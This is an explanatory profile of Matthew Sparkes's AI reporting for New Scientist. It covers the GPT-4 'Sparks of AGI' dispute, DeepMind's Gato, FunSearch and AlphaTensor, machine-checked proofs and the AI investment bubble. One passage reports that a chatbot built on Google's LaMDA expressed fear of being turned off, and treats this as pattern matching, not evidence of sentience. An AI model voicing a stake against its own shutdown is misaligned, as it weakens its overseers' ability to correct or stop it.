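# Matthew Sparkes's reporting on artificial intelligence for New Scientist

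## Who Matthew Sparkes is and what his AI reporting consists of

Matthew Sparkes is a technology reporter at New Scientist, a London popular science weekly first published in 1956, with a circulation of about 127,000 in 2023. He writes about artificial intelligence (AI), computing, cryptography, space and nuclear technology, and has said he has covered AI's failures for years. His AI stories range from single experiments to the money behind the industry.

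This account is based on library catalogue entries, Sparkes's own public posts and the research he reported on, not on the full text of his articles. Most of the catalogue entries come from OverDrive, which lends digital magazines through public libraries and publishes a contents list for each issue. A full entry has a headline, a summary of a sentence or two (the standfirst) and the writer's name (the byline). Shorter items often have only a headline. For example, the entry for a March 2026 New Scientist item headed "AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes" doesn't name the writer. Sparkes has almost certainly written more about AI than anyone could trace this way.

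### Career and beat

Sparkes has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from the University of East Anglia, according to *Matthew Sparkes*, a profile on Live Forever Club, a site for people interested in longevity. He was writing for New Scientist by July 2021, when he covered wearable health sensors powered by fingertip sweat.

By then he had probably been a technology journalist for well over a decade. ITPro's *Matthew Sparkes*, an author page on a British news site for IT professionals, lists many short articles under that name. The articles have no dates, but the events they cover show roughly when some were written. Several are about Dan Kaminsky, the security researcher who in 2008 revealed a serious flaw in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Another describes people lining up on London's Regent Street for the first iPhone,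 which went on sale in Britain in November 2007. The site gives no biography, so only the name and the subject matter suggest that this is the same Matthew Sparkes. The articles cover subjects that fit well, including security holes, missing government laptops and ministers' plans to store everyone's calls and emails.

Sparkes has continued to cover similar subjects at New Scientist. In spring 2022 he reported researchers' claims that someone had targeted the British prime minister's office with Pegasus, commercial spyware that takes over a phone. The magazine ran the story near the front of the issue. In October 2023 he covered accusations that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had deliberately weakened cryptography standards. Banks, browsers and phone makers follow these published standards to encrypt data, so a hidden weakness in one would expose a great deal of private traffic to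 anyone who knew of it. Such accusations are hard to settle because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake.

Sparkes has also covered the war in Ukraine. In August 2022 he reported Ukrainian officials' warning that shelling near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant could cause a radiation leak, and New Scientist made it the lead news story. Two years later, when Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region, he asked what Ukraine should do now that it had a chance to gain the upper hand. For a feature in the issue of 28 February 2026, he visited factories and military training schools to report on the drone industry that Ukraine had built from scratch since the invasion.

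Live Forever Club also lists some of his less grim stories. One, from December 2023, is about a robotic third arm that the wearer steers by breathing and eye movements. Another, from November 2025, is about engineers who turned a mosquito's mouthpart into a very fine, very cheap nozzle for 3D printing.

### The AI stories, and who else writes them

In spring 2023, Sparkes covered a claim by Microsoft researchers about machines with general intelligence. That October, in the same issue as the NSA story, he wrote an analysis of AI's electricity use. Data centres house the chips that train and run AI systems, and they draw more power as more people use those systems. The piece raised the possibility that AI could consume as much energy as whole countries. That comparison covers a wide range, since Iceland uses about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and Germany roughly 500.

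Sparkes's reporting for New Scientist also covers computer science beyond chatbots. In 2024 he wrote about a Google experiment on how life might begin. The researchers filled a computer's memory with random scraps of code and let pairs of scraps run together and rewrite one another. Scraps that could copy themselves appeared and spread. In February of that year he covered a system that uses AI and a 3D printer to make natural-looking prosthetic eyes faster than existing methods.

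By summer 2026 he was writing about the AI companies as institutions. He reported in New Scientist that philosophers were joining the companies to help them understand consciousness and improve their models. In the issue of 25 July 2026, he wrote about the rivalry between the United States and China and asked why alarm over powerful Chinese models had waned. New Scientist billed this as a "surprising era" in the AI arms race. The question's premise, that the alarm had waned, itself needs evidence.

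Other writers also cover AI for New Scientist. Alex Wilkins, a reporter at the magazine, wrote an analysis in August 2024 of the design behind ChatGPT and what would happen if it failed to deliver the human-level skills that technology firms hoped for. Wilkins also wrote the July 2025 story on whether AI was about to change mathematics. The 2023 issue in which Sparkes covered the Microsoft claim also included Chris Stokel-Walker's analysis of a fake image of a fashionably dressed pope and the misinformation that image generators make easy to produce.

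Each issue of New Scientist opens with a leader, an unsigned editorial that gives the magazine's position rather than Sparkes's. The leader that accompanied his energy analysis was about how to balance energy-hungry AI against the push to cut carbon emissions. The editors treated the growth of AI as a problem to manage, whereas his piece was headlined with the question of whether to worry at all.

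### How much an article reveals about its writer

Sparkes's own views are hard to work out because some kinds of article he and his colleagues write let a reporter express far more opinion than others.

A news report describes what somebody found, claimed or did, and by custom the writer leaves out any personal verdict. The writer or an editor may choose the story, and the writer then decides whom to ask for comment and how much space to give the answers. When Sparkes reported the accusations against the NSA, he was not making them. A sceptical quotation reveals even less about his views, because science reporters routinely ask outside experts about new results, and some of those experts will be unimpressed. His choice of sources in any single story is weak evidence of his views. A consistent lean across dozens of stories would be stronger evidence, although some of it might still come from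 his editors.

The October 2023 energy piece was labelled an analysis, a format in which the writer may weigh the evidence in his own voice and reach a conclusion. Readers who can see the argument of such a piece can fairly hold Sparkes to it. They should be slower to treat it as a conviction, because an analysis usually answers a question in that week's news, and the answer may change with new figures.

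A signed comment is strong evidence of what its writer thinks, because the piece exists to give his opinion. A post on his own social media account is also strong evidence, because no editor has shaped the wording. But posts are short and people write them fast, so one may overstate what its author would defend at length. Book reviews are close to comment, but a reviewer is judging a book and can admire how an author argues while rejecting the conclusion. New Scientist's reporters also sometimes review books outside their beat, as Wilkins did in February 2026 with a book about the planets.

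Headlines and standfirsts make up most of the catalogue record, but they call for the most caution because editors often write them, and they have to fit a space and attract readers. One story, from the issue of 7 March 2026, was about a ban on social media for children that Parliament was considering. Adults may have to prove their age under such a ban, because a site has to check everybody's age to keep children out. The New Scientist headline was a prediction that a ban "will erode adults' privacy", but according to the standfirst, the legislation "could" put adults' data at risk and "may not" make children safer. Anyone who read only the headline would credit Sparkes with a firm forecast rather than a concern.

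Compression can also distort the science. The standfirst for the article on the Google experiment described virtual life forms emerging from randomness "with no rules or direction". Code always follows the rules of its programming language, but the experiment had no goal, since the researchers set no score that rewarded some scraps of code over others. The missing goal is what makes the result interesting, and the article may well have explained it properly. It would be unfair to blame Sparkes for the standfirst's looser wording without knowing who wrote it.

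New Scientist's standfirsts tend to end with the writer's name and a verb such as "reports", "finds", "asks" or "says". The choice of verb seems to be house style, and it doesn't reliably show whether the writer is neutral or committed to a view. "Says" appears with Sparkes's energy analysis, where he had room for a view, but also with the Google story, which announces a result. Wilkins's analysis of ChatGPT's design uses "asks".

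### Language models, preprints and general intelligence

Much of Sparkes's AI reporting since 2023 concerns large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these AI systems on very large amounts of text, split into words and parts of words, to predict which piece comes next. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that piece more likely, then repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the model produces one piece, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. After this initial training, developers train the model further, partly on human judgements of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant rather than an autocomplete. The transformer,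 the "T" in ChatGPT and the subject of Wilkins's analysis, is the design that makes this work at scale. It lets the model draw on any earlier part of the text when it predicts the next piece.

Researchers disagree about how much understanding comes out of all that prediction, and they often argue about it in preprints. A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review, in which other specialists check it for a journal or conference. AI researchers rely on preprints because the field moves faster than journals do. Companies can also post them about their own products. The authors may later correct or withdraw a preprint. A reporter who covers one in its first week does so before any referee has given an opinion, so the outside experts he calls do some of the referees' job. This is another reason not to mistake an expert's quoted doubt for the reporter's own.

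Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person, but definitions differ. One researcher may be satisfied by a system that answers hard questions across many subjects, while another may want it to learn an unfamiliar job and keep doing it for months without help. The two could agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it was AGI. In 2023, when the Microsoft researchers said that AGI was within reach, Sparkes reported in New Scientist that some others in the field were sceptical.

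## Can chatbots think? The 2023 analysis of Microsoft's claims about GPT-4

Sparkes's analysis of the Microsoft claim appeared in New Scientist's issue of 1 April 2023 under the headline "Are chatbots really able to think like people?" According to the standfirst, the dispute was over whether AGI was within reach. These are different questions, since a machine could do most intellectual work as well as a person but in a way no person does. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Microsoft team, held a view close to this and would have answered no to the headline. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded that March, he said the model his team had tested could solve olympiad-level maths problems and still make primary school mistakes when adding two numbers, which he called "clearly not human-like intelligence".

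The standfirst was also milder than the claim. "Within reach" puts AGI in the future, whereas Bubeck and his colleagues wrote that an early, incomplete version had arguably arrived.

### What the Microsoft researchers tested

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page preprint by Microsoft researchers, examined GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the same month. Microsoft was not a neutral examiner. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a May 2023 New York Times report that Khaleej Times republished, and its researchers had months of early access to the model.

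Bubeck didn't trust benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to score AI systems. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and if it included the questions and answers, a high score might show only recall. He had reason to suspect this because GPT-4 could reproduce a hidden code from Google's BIG-bench collection, which a model should be able to do only if its training data included the collection's files.

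Tests designed for people had a different flaw. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it beat every human user of the practice site on the Amazon questions. Bubeck still thought it misleading to say that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, so they don't check, but GPT-4 started every session with no memory of the previous one.

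The team therefore made up its own tasks, many of them deliberately odd. In one, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. Although GPT-4 had no physical experience of such objects, it suggested setting the eggs on the book in three rows with gaps between them, then laying the laptop on top as a flat platform for the next layer. Spreading the load over nine eggs makes the pile possible.

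The test that won Bubeck over was inspired by his three-year-old daughter's love of unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making pictures by writing code that gives the position of each line and shape. The drawing was abstract, but it had a horn, a tail and legs in the right places. Bubeck was sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for GPT-4 to copy, though that is hard to know. A follow-up test is better evidence that it wasn't copying. The researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn. It put the horn back, which required working out where the head was from a list of shapes and coordinates.

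GPT-4 did much worse at a puzzle that most people could solve with pencil and paper. Bubeck's example was the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. GPT-4 had to change one digit to reach a different total. If the target is 591, the total has to rise by 3. Adding one to the 3 raises it by 7, and adding one to the last digit of 27 raises it by 21, but changing the 7 to an 8 raises it by exactly 3. A solver has to test changes before settling on an answer. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and then defended its choice. According to Bubeck, it defended the mistake because the mistake had become part of the text it was predicting from.

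He also acknowledged other limits. GPT-4 made things up. When the researchers asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it named the wrong gate. It couldn't easily learn a new concept without retraining. It also hadn't produced new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human had proved, and Bubeck thought that doing so might be the real test of intelligence.

These admissions matter because the paper defined AGI as systems with broad abilities at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, a definition quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 planned badly and lost what it had learned as soon as a session ended. He therefore called it "lowercase" AGI, and thought that adding memory and learning would justify the capital letters.

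### The objections and the replies

The day after Microsoft's announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the methods behind ChatGPT, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so other scientists had to take the results on faith.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests properly either. The Microsoft team had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Someone who got nonsense from the egg puzzle would therefore not have refuted the team's result. In the report that Khaleej Times carried, Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that big companies were using the research paper as a format for PR. He pointed out that the Microsoft paper's introduction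 described its approach as subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and had picked "sparks" for the title to catch other researchers' imagination.

Bubeck had given up on benchmarks because a question that looks new may resemble one in the training data, and Marcus distrusted the whole exercise for the same reason. They disagreed about whether inventing tasks solved the problem. Marcus thought nobody could tell without seeing the training data. He also passed on the computer scientist Ernie Davis's worry that, because OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training text, a puzzle might be new only the first time somebody typed it in.

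The missing horn test holds up fairly well against this objection because the researchers had altered the program themselves, but it is only one demonstration. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, said that GPT-4's behaviours were "not always consistent", and a collection of striking examples can't show how often the model would fail at similar tasks.

Microsoft's definition of AGI was the easiest part of its claim to attack. Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or the early chatbot Eliza might also count as an early and incomplete AGI, which is a fair question because "incomplete" has no lower limit. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) compares Microsoft's definition with three others, and whether GPT-4 qualifies depends a good deal on which one is used. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable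 work. GPT-4 was nowhere near that, partly because so many common jobs involve manual work. Marcus's own definition includes reliability, which GPT-4 also lacked.

Andrea Martin, who studies language and computation at a Max Planck institute, objected to the idea of general intelligence itself. Clark (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom*, quoted her calling AGI a "red herring". She argued that general intelligence, even in people, mainly means that a score on one test predicts the score on another, and that there is little evidence of a single underlying trait. Bubeck partly answered critics with very high standards for machine intelligence. He said in the podcast that people get confused when their surroundings change and make poor decisions all day long, so it makes no sense to demand that an intelligent machine cope with everything or always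 choose best.

Other critics accepted the demonstrations but disputed what they meant. Baum and Villasenor cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that we often "mistake performance for competence". A person who can explain how to stack eggs can usually stack them and would notice if one cracked, but a language model may only be able to give the explanation. *Sparks* revived an older version of this argument, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet. He argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, raised a more practical concern, telling Wired in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that talk of highly intelligent systems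 encourages people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed.

Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Clark that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, which language models have, but that "they are not thinking at all". On her view, the answer to New Scientist's headline question is no, though the Microsoft researchers were at least partly right.

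### Gato and LaMDA, a year earlier

Sparkes had covered similar claims twice in 2022. In May he wrote about Gato, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, under the headline "A breakthrough moment for AI?" DeepMind had trained a single neural network to do about 600 tasks, including chatting, playing video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Most AI systems at the time did one kind of task. The Decoder reported that Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, had announced that "The Game is Over". He meant that reaching AGI was now mostly a matter of making such models bigger, faster and better supplied with data.

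Gato's results were more modest than that. It reached at least half of the reference score in over 450 of its simulated tasks, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, and matched or beat the average human at 23 of 51 Atari games. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes correctly in about half its attempts, roughly level with a system built only for that job. The range of tasks was impressive, but Gato mastered few of them. Marcus told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that downes.ca reproduced, that Gato was "far from being 'intelligent'". Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind, saw little evidence in it that scale alone would produce human-level generalisation. The standfirst likewise said that Gato "isn't truly intelligent", whereas the one on GPT-4, ten months later, described a disagreement without giving a verdict.

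In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient, meaning that it could feel and was aware of itself. He had been testing the model for hate speech, and his evidence was a set of nine transcribed conversations. In one of them, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a chatbot built on the model expressed a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, partly because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. The transcripts are poor evidence of sentience because LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people who write about being switched off or dying tend to mention fear. It would probably have produced such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

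The experts who spoke to New Scientist thought so too. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute described LaMDA as an impressive model doing sophisticated pattern matching, and Adrian Hilton of the University of Surrey suspected that Lemoine was treating a machine as a person. Roslin quoted both of them, and Sparkes, in *Ghost in the Machine*. Sparkes wrote that people tend to take fluent language as a sign of true intelligence, but also that it "remains unclear" whether enough training data could one day produce an artificial mind. That reservation is the closest he comes to stating his own opinion in these three stories. It was also more cautious than the general reaction, which Roslin described as almost universal mockery.

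### How the doubts look in December 2026

The doubt about planning has held up least well. Bubeck suspected in 2023 that next-word prediction might work well for training a model but be too limited for producing answers, because the model couldn't go back over its mistakes. From 2024, developers trained models to write out long workings before answering, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail, as the digit puzzle requires.

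METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, tracks the effect by measuring how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. A model could not complete programming tasks this long by picking digits at random.

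The same measurement partly supports the complaint about reliability, since a model still fails half the time on 27-hour tasks, a rate no employer would accept from a programmer. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, Marcus wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that the recurring technical problems were inherent to language models, though he was modestly optimistic about reaching AGI by some other route. The faults have persisted, but models can do much more despite them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4's successors would be no closer to general ability.

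Models have also begun to produce the kind of new knowledge that Bubeck said was beyond GPT-4. He had imagined a future system proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had found with its model, Claude. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result is difficult to reconcile with the objection that Caswell Barry, a neuroscientist at University College London, made to Clark in 2023, that he saw no solid sign that language models could generate and manipulate abstract concepts.

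It is harder to say who was right about scale. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. De Freitas can cite the far greater computing power developers have since used, while Shanahan can cite changes in how they train models and how models arrive at answers.

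The objection to the definition has held up best. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Marcus, tried to meet it by using a well-tested theory of human intelligence. The paper divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and adapts tests designed for people to score AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. The most serious gap was in storing long-term memories, the weakness Bubeck had named two years earlier, but this is only one of the ten abilities and can explain at most 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. The paper describes the overall profile as "jagged", with great strength in knowledge and severe weakness in memory. Few people have a mind like that, which supports Bubeck's answer to the headline.

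The scores are more than a year old and predate every model of 2026. Even with newer ones, researchers would probably still disagree about what to call the result. Four academics, two of them philosophers, have argued in a Nature commentary that today's systems already count as generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Nobody has vindicated Lemoine, and a chatbot's description of its own feelings is still as weak as evidence as it was in 2022, for the reason Weller gave. But researchers now take the question seriously. An article in Scientific American noted that philosophers, AI experts and policy makers are investigating whether chatbots could be conscious, and the philosophers in Sparkes's 2026 story were going to work on consciousness inside AI companies.

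## Reports on single studies: mathematics, misbehaving models and chatbot security

In March 2023 Bubeck said that GPT-4 hadn't produced new knowledge. That December, in *DeepMind AI with built-in fact-checker makes mathematical discoveries* (2023), Sparkes reported on a system that came closer, DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model to beat the best known answers to some open problems in mathematics. No other story about AI and mathematics can be tied to Sparkes by name. No record names him as the author of a story on a safety study, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to give answers its developers trained it to refuse) or another attack on chatbots, though he may have written some.

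### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result is about a puzzle familiar to players of the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four properties (number, colour, shape and shading), each with three possible values. Three cards make a "set" if, for every property, they are either all the same or all different. The puzzle is to find the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without any three making a set, which is 20.

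Mathematicians call such a collection a cap set, and they ask the same question about cards with more properties. With eight properties there are 6,561 possible cards, and the number of ways to choose some of them has nearly 2,000 digits, so no computer can try them all. But checking a proposed answer is easy. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a set, so a program only has to check whether each pair's third card is in the collection. A collection of 512 cards has 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check in a moment.

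FunSearch relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. The researchers wrote a program that goes through all the cards in some order and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. The language model writes only the short piece of code that decides the order. A second program, the evaluator, runs the result, discards code that crashes, takes too long or breaks the rules, and scores the rest by the number of cards kept. FunSearch then shows the model a couple of the better attempts and asks for an improved version. It repeats this around a million times, keeping several separate groups of programs so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other idea.

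Most of what the model writes is useless, but this matters little when the evaluator can easily discard it. For eight properties, FunSearch found a cap set of 512, beating the previous best of 496. Its output was a program that people could read, so mathematicians could study how the set was built.

The result didn't settle the cap set problem, because finding 512 cards doesn't prove that 513 is impossible. Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of properties increases. Using other collections that FunSearch found, the researchers showed that each extra property multiplies the size by at least 2.2202 in the long run, up from 2.2180. This closed very little of the gap to the best upper limit, about 2.756, which Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, had proved with Dion Gijswijt in 2016.

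The researchers also tried FunSearch on a more practical problem, packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A common rule is to put each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule did this only when the fit was very tight. Otherwise it chose a bin with more space, because a small gap usually stays empty. This rule used fewer bins than the standard rules on the test problems.

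"Fact-checker" in the New Scientist headline is a misleading name for the evaluator. A fact-checker compares a statement with what people already know, whereas the evaluator runs code and counts. It works only where somebody can write a program to score an answer, which isn't possible for most of the questions people put to chatbots. A reader could easily have concluded that DeepMind had found a way to stop chatbots making things up. The standfirst was more precise, mentioning only mathematical problems, but it also described the method as a way to "harness the creativity of chatbots". Google had trained the model in FunSearch to write code, and FunSearch did not use it as a chatbot.

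The standfirst said DeepMind "claims" to have developed the method, while the headline stated the discoveries as fact. The headline was justified here because the paper had passed peer review at Nature and anyone with a computer could check the 512 cards.

### AlphaTensor, the system before it

DeepMind had used a similar approach a year earlier with AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. There is no evidence that Sparkes covered AlphaTensor, but it helps explain what was new about FunSearch, and its results are an example of how quickly a report on one study can go out of date.

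A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly to draw graphics, simulate physics and run neural networks. Suppose the rows of one two-by-two matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), and the rows of another are (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of their product is af + bh. Each of the four entries needs two such multiplications, for a total of eight.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of his seven products are a(f − h) and (a + b)h. Their sum is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh, the top right entry. That entry still takes two multiplications, but (a + b)h is also used for the top left entry and a(f − h) for the bottom right. Sharing products this way removes one multiplication overall but requires more additions. The reduction grows with size because a four-by-four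 matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are themselves two-by-two matrices. Strassen's method then takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Seven multiplications is the minimum for two-by-two matrices, but nobody knew whether 49 was the minimum for four-by-four. DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game that starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers recording which products contribute to which entries of the answer. Each move stands for one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player tries to reduce the table to zeros in as few moves as possible, and any sequence that reaches all zeros is a correct method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* compared the game to a Rubik's Cube, which has 18 possible moves at each step, whereas even fairly simple matrix problems can have more than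 a trillion.

AlphaTensor learned by playing, as DeepMind's earlier systems had learned chess and Go. It found a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices that takes 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. That arithmetic has uses in cryptography and error-correcting codes, but it doesn't help with graphics or neural networks, which need ordinary numbers. Some of AlphaTensor's other improvements work in ordinary arithmetic, such as a method for multiplying a four-by-five matrix by a five-by-five one in 76 steps instead of 80.

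DeepMind (2022) described AlphaTensor as the first AI system for discovering new, efficient and provably correct algorithms for tasks such as matrix multiplication. Josh Alman, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Quanta that it was "a very neat result". In *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, J. M. Landsberg, a mathematician at Texas A&M University, said it "has not advanced our scientific knowledge", though it had created interest in the problem. Other experts quoted there doubted that the new algorithms would make any practical difference.

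The title of that article refers to a human improvement on AlphaTensor's result. AlphaTensor had cut the steps for multiplying five-by-five matrices in modulo 2 arithmetic from 98 to 96. Less than two weeks after DeepMind's announcement, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz cut them to 95, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022). This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it sounds, because they started from DeepMind's solution, which had shown them that fewer steps were possible.

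AlphaTensor could play only its matrix game, but researchers could give FunSearch any problem for which they could write an evaluator. In May 2025 DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, which rewrites whole programs rather than one short piece. It multiplied four-by-four matrices in 48 steps using complex numbers, beating Strassen's 49, which had been the record outside modulo 2 arithmetic for 56 years. About a month later, other researchers found a 48-step method that doesn't need complex numbers.

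Theorists care more about how the work grows for very large matrices. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the school method and by seven with Strassen's. By 2025 the best known method had cut this factor to about 5.2, though it would be faster only for matrices too large for any real computer. OpenAI suggested in a paper published in November 2026 that the lowest possible factor is about 4.8.

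### From checked examples to checked proofs

FunSearch's evaluator could confirm that a collection of cards obeyed the rules, but most theorems cover infinitely many cases, which no program can check one by one. Researchers needed a program that could check proofs instead, and they used Lean.

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a geometry system, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems took up to three days on a problem. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

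Somebody has to read proofs written in English, a problem that FunSearch avoided. That month, Wilkins wrote for New Scientist (2025) about models that were beginning to check proofs, and some of the people he spoke to wondered how useful the models could be.

Pushmeet Kohli (2026) of DeepMind argues that many of the hardest scientific problems are essentially problems of search and reasoning, in which people generate hypotheses, test them and discard the ones that fail. FunSearch fits this description well because a computer can check a cap set in a moment. Other sciences fit it less well because testing takes much longer, years in the case of a drug trial.

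A January 2026 item in Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Artificial intelligence* described how researchers had used specially trained AI systems to find many new candidates for places where the equations of fluid flow break down. There is a $1 million prize for showing where they do. But these candidates are only leads, and someone still has to prove that the equations fail there.

The Riemann hypothesis also needed a general proof. It says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but that didn't prove it for the rest. The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 covers them all. It was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends on Lean. A 76,000-line version followed within days. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November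 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that his own computer checks had confirmed both versions.

People still had to check that the statement at the top of the Lean file was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean verifies the steps of a proof but not whether the right theorem has been stated. Alpöge also guided the approach. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said, as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By 2026 the model was doing much more of the mathematics than in FunSearch, where people had chosen the problem, written the evaluator and supplied most of the program.

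### What gets lost in a report on one study

A short news story can explain FunSearch's main idea quite well: one program generates possible solutions, another tests them, and the good ones are used to produce better ones. It can also report the improvement from 496 to 512. It's much harder to fit in how much of the work people did, and a headline in which an AI "makes mathematical discoveries" leaves them out altogether. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with the risks of new technology, shared the story on its website as only the headline, one sentence and Sparkes's name.

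Failures are also hard to report because researchers choose which problems to put in a paper, and a reporter may never learn how many others they tried without success. Sparkes could have asked DeepMind, but he couldn't have found out from the published results alone. Specialists have to judge whether a small improvement matters, and they disagreed about AlphaTensor.

A report that correctly gave AlphaTensor's five-by-five record on the day of the announcement was out of date less than two weeks later. News magazines rarely return to a story because a record has gone from 96 to 95, so many readers will have seen only the first figure. The cap set result was safer to report, because the 512 cards will still obey the rules even if someone finds a larger collection.

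*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a dataset of paired accounts of the same scientific finding, labelled by how similar their information is. The researchers trained a model on these pairs and used it to compare many reports with the original papers. They found that news outlets differed systematically in how faithfully they conveyed results, as did individual people. However, the model measures similarity to the paper rather than accuracy, so a reporter who repeated a company's overstatement word for word would score better than one who corrected it.

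## The AI investment bubble, driverless taxis and chatbot companions

Sparkes had more room for his own opinions in an October 2025 article on the AI bubble, an August 2025 comment on driverless taxis in London and a January 2026 review of a book about relationships with chatbots. He was sceptical about the investment in AI but didn't expect a crash to end the technology. He wrote about driverless taxis as a cyclist who had had bad experiences with human drivers.

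### The AI bubble

According to the headline on Sparkes's article, the AI bubble was heading for a burst but AI would survive it. In an investment bubble, people pay more for something than its earnings can justify because they expect the price to keep rising. The bubble bursts when enough of them change their minds, which depends on prices, debts and revenue. AI's survival would then depend on whether people could keep using and improving it after investors stopped paying.

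In an opening paragraph that Holburn (2025) shared with a mailing list in *The AI bubble is heading towards a burst*, Sparkes wrote that AI spending of hundreds of billions of dollars "seem[s] to have inflated" a global bubble. He was less cautious about the revenue from AI services, calling it "meagre" and warning that it couldn't cover the debts. Debt matters because a company that borrows to build a data centre has to pay its lenders even if customers don't turn up, whereas one that uses its shareholders' money can disappoint them and carry on.

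Many people with more financial expertise were worried too. That October, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared share prices with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier, and the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall had become more likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that investors were overexcited. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, expected AI to create huge value but thought that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money", according to *AI's double bubble trouble*.

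*Is the AI industry in a bubble* reports that in Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, the share who saw a bubble in AI stocks rose from 41% in September 2025 to 54% in October. The companies' prospects can hardly have changed that much in a month, so the survey is better evidence of investors' mood than of what the shares were worth.

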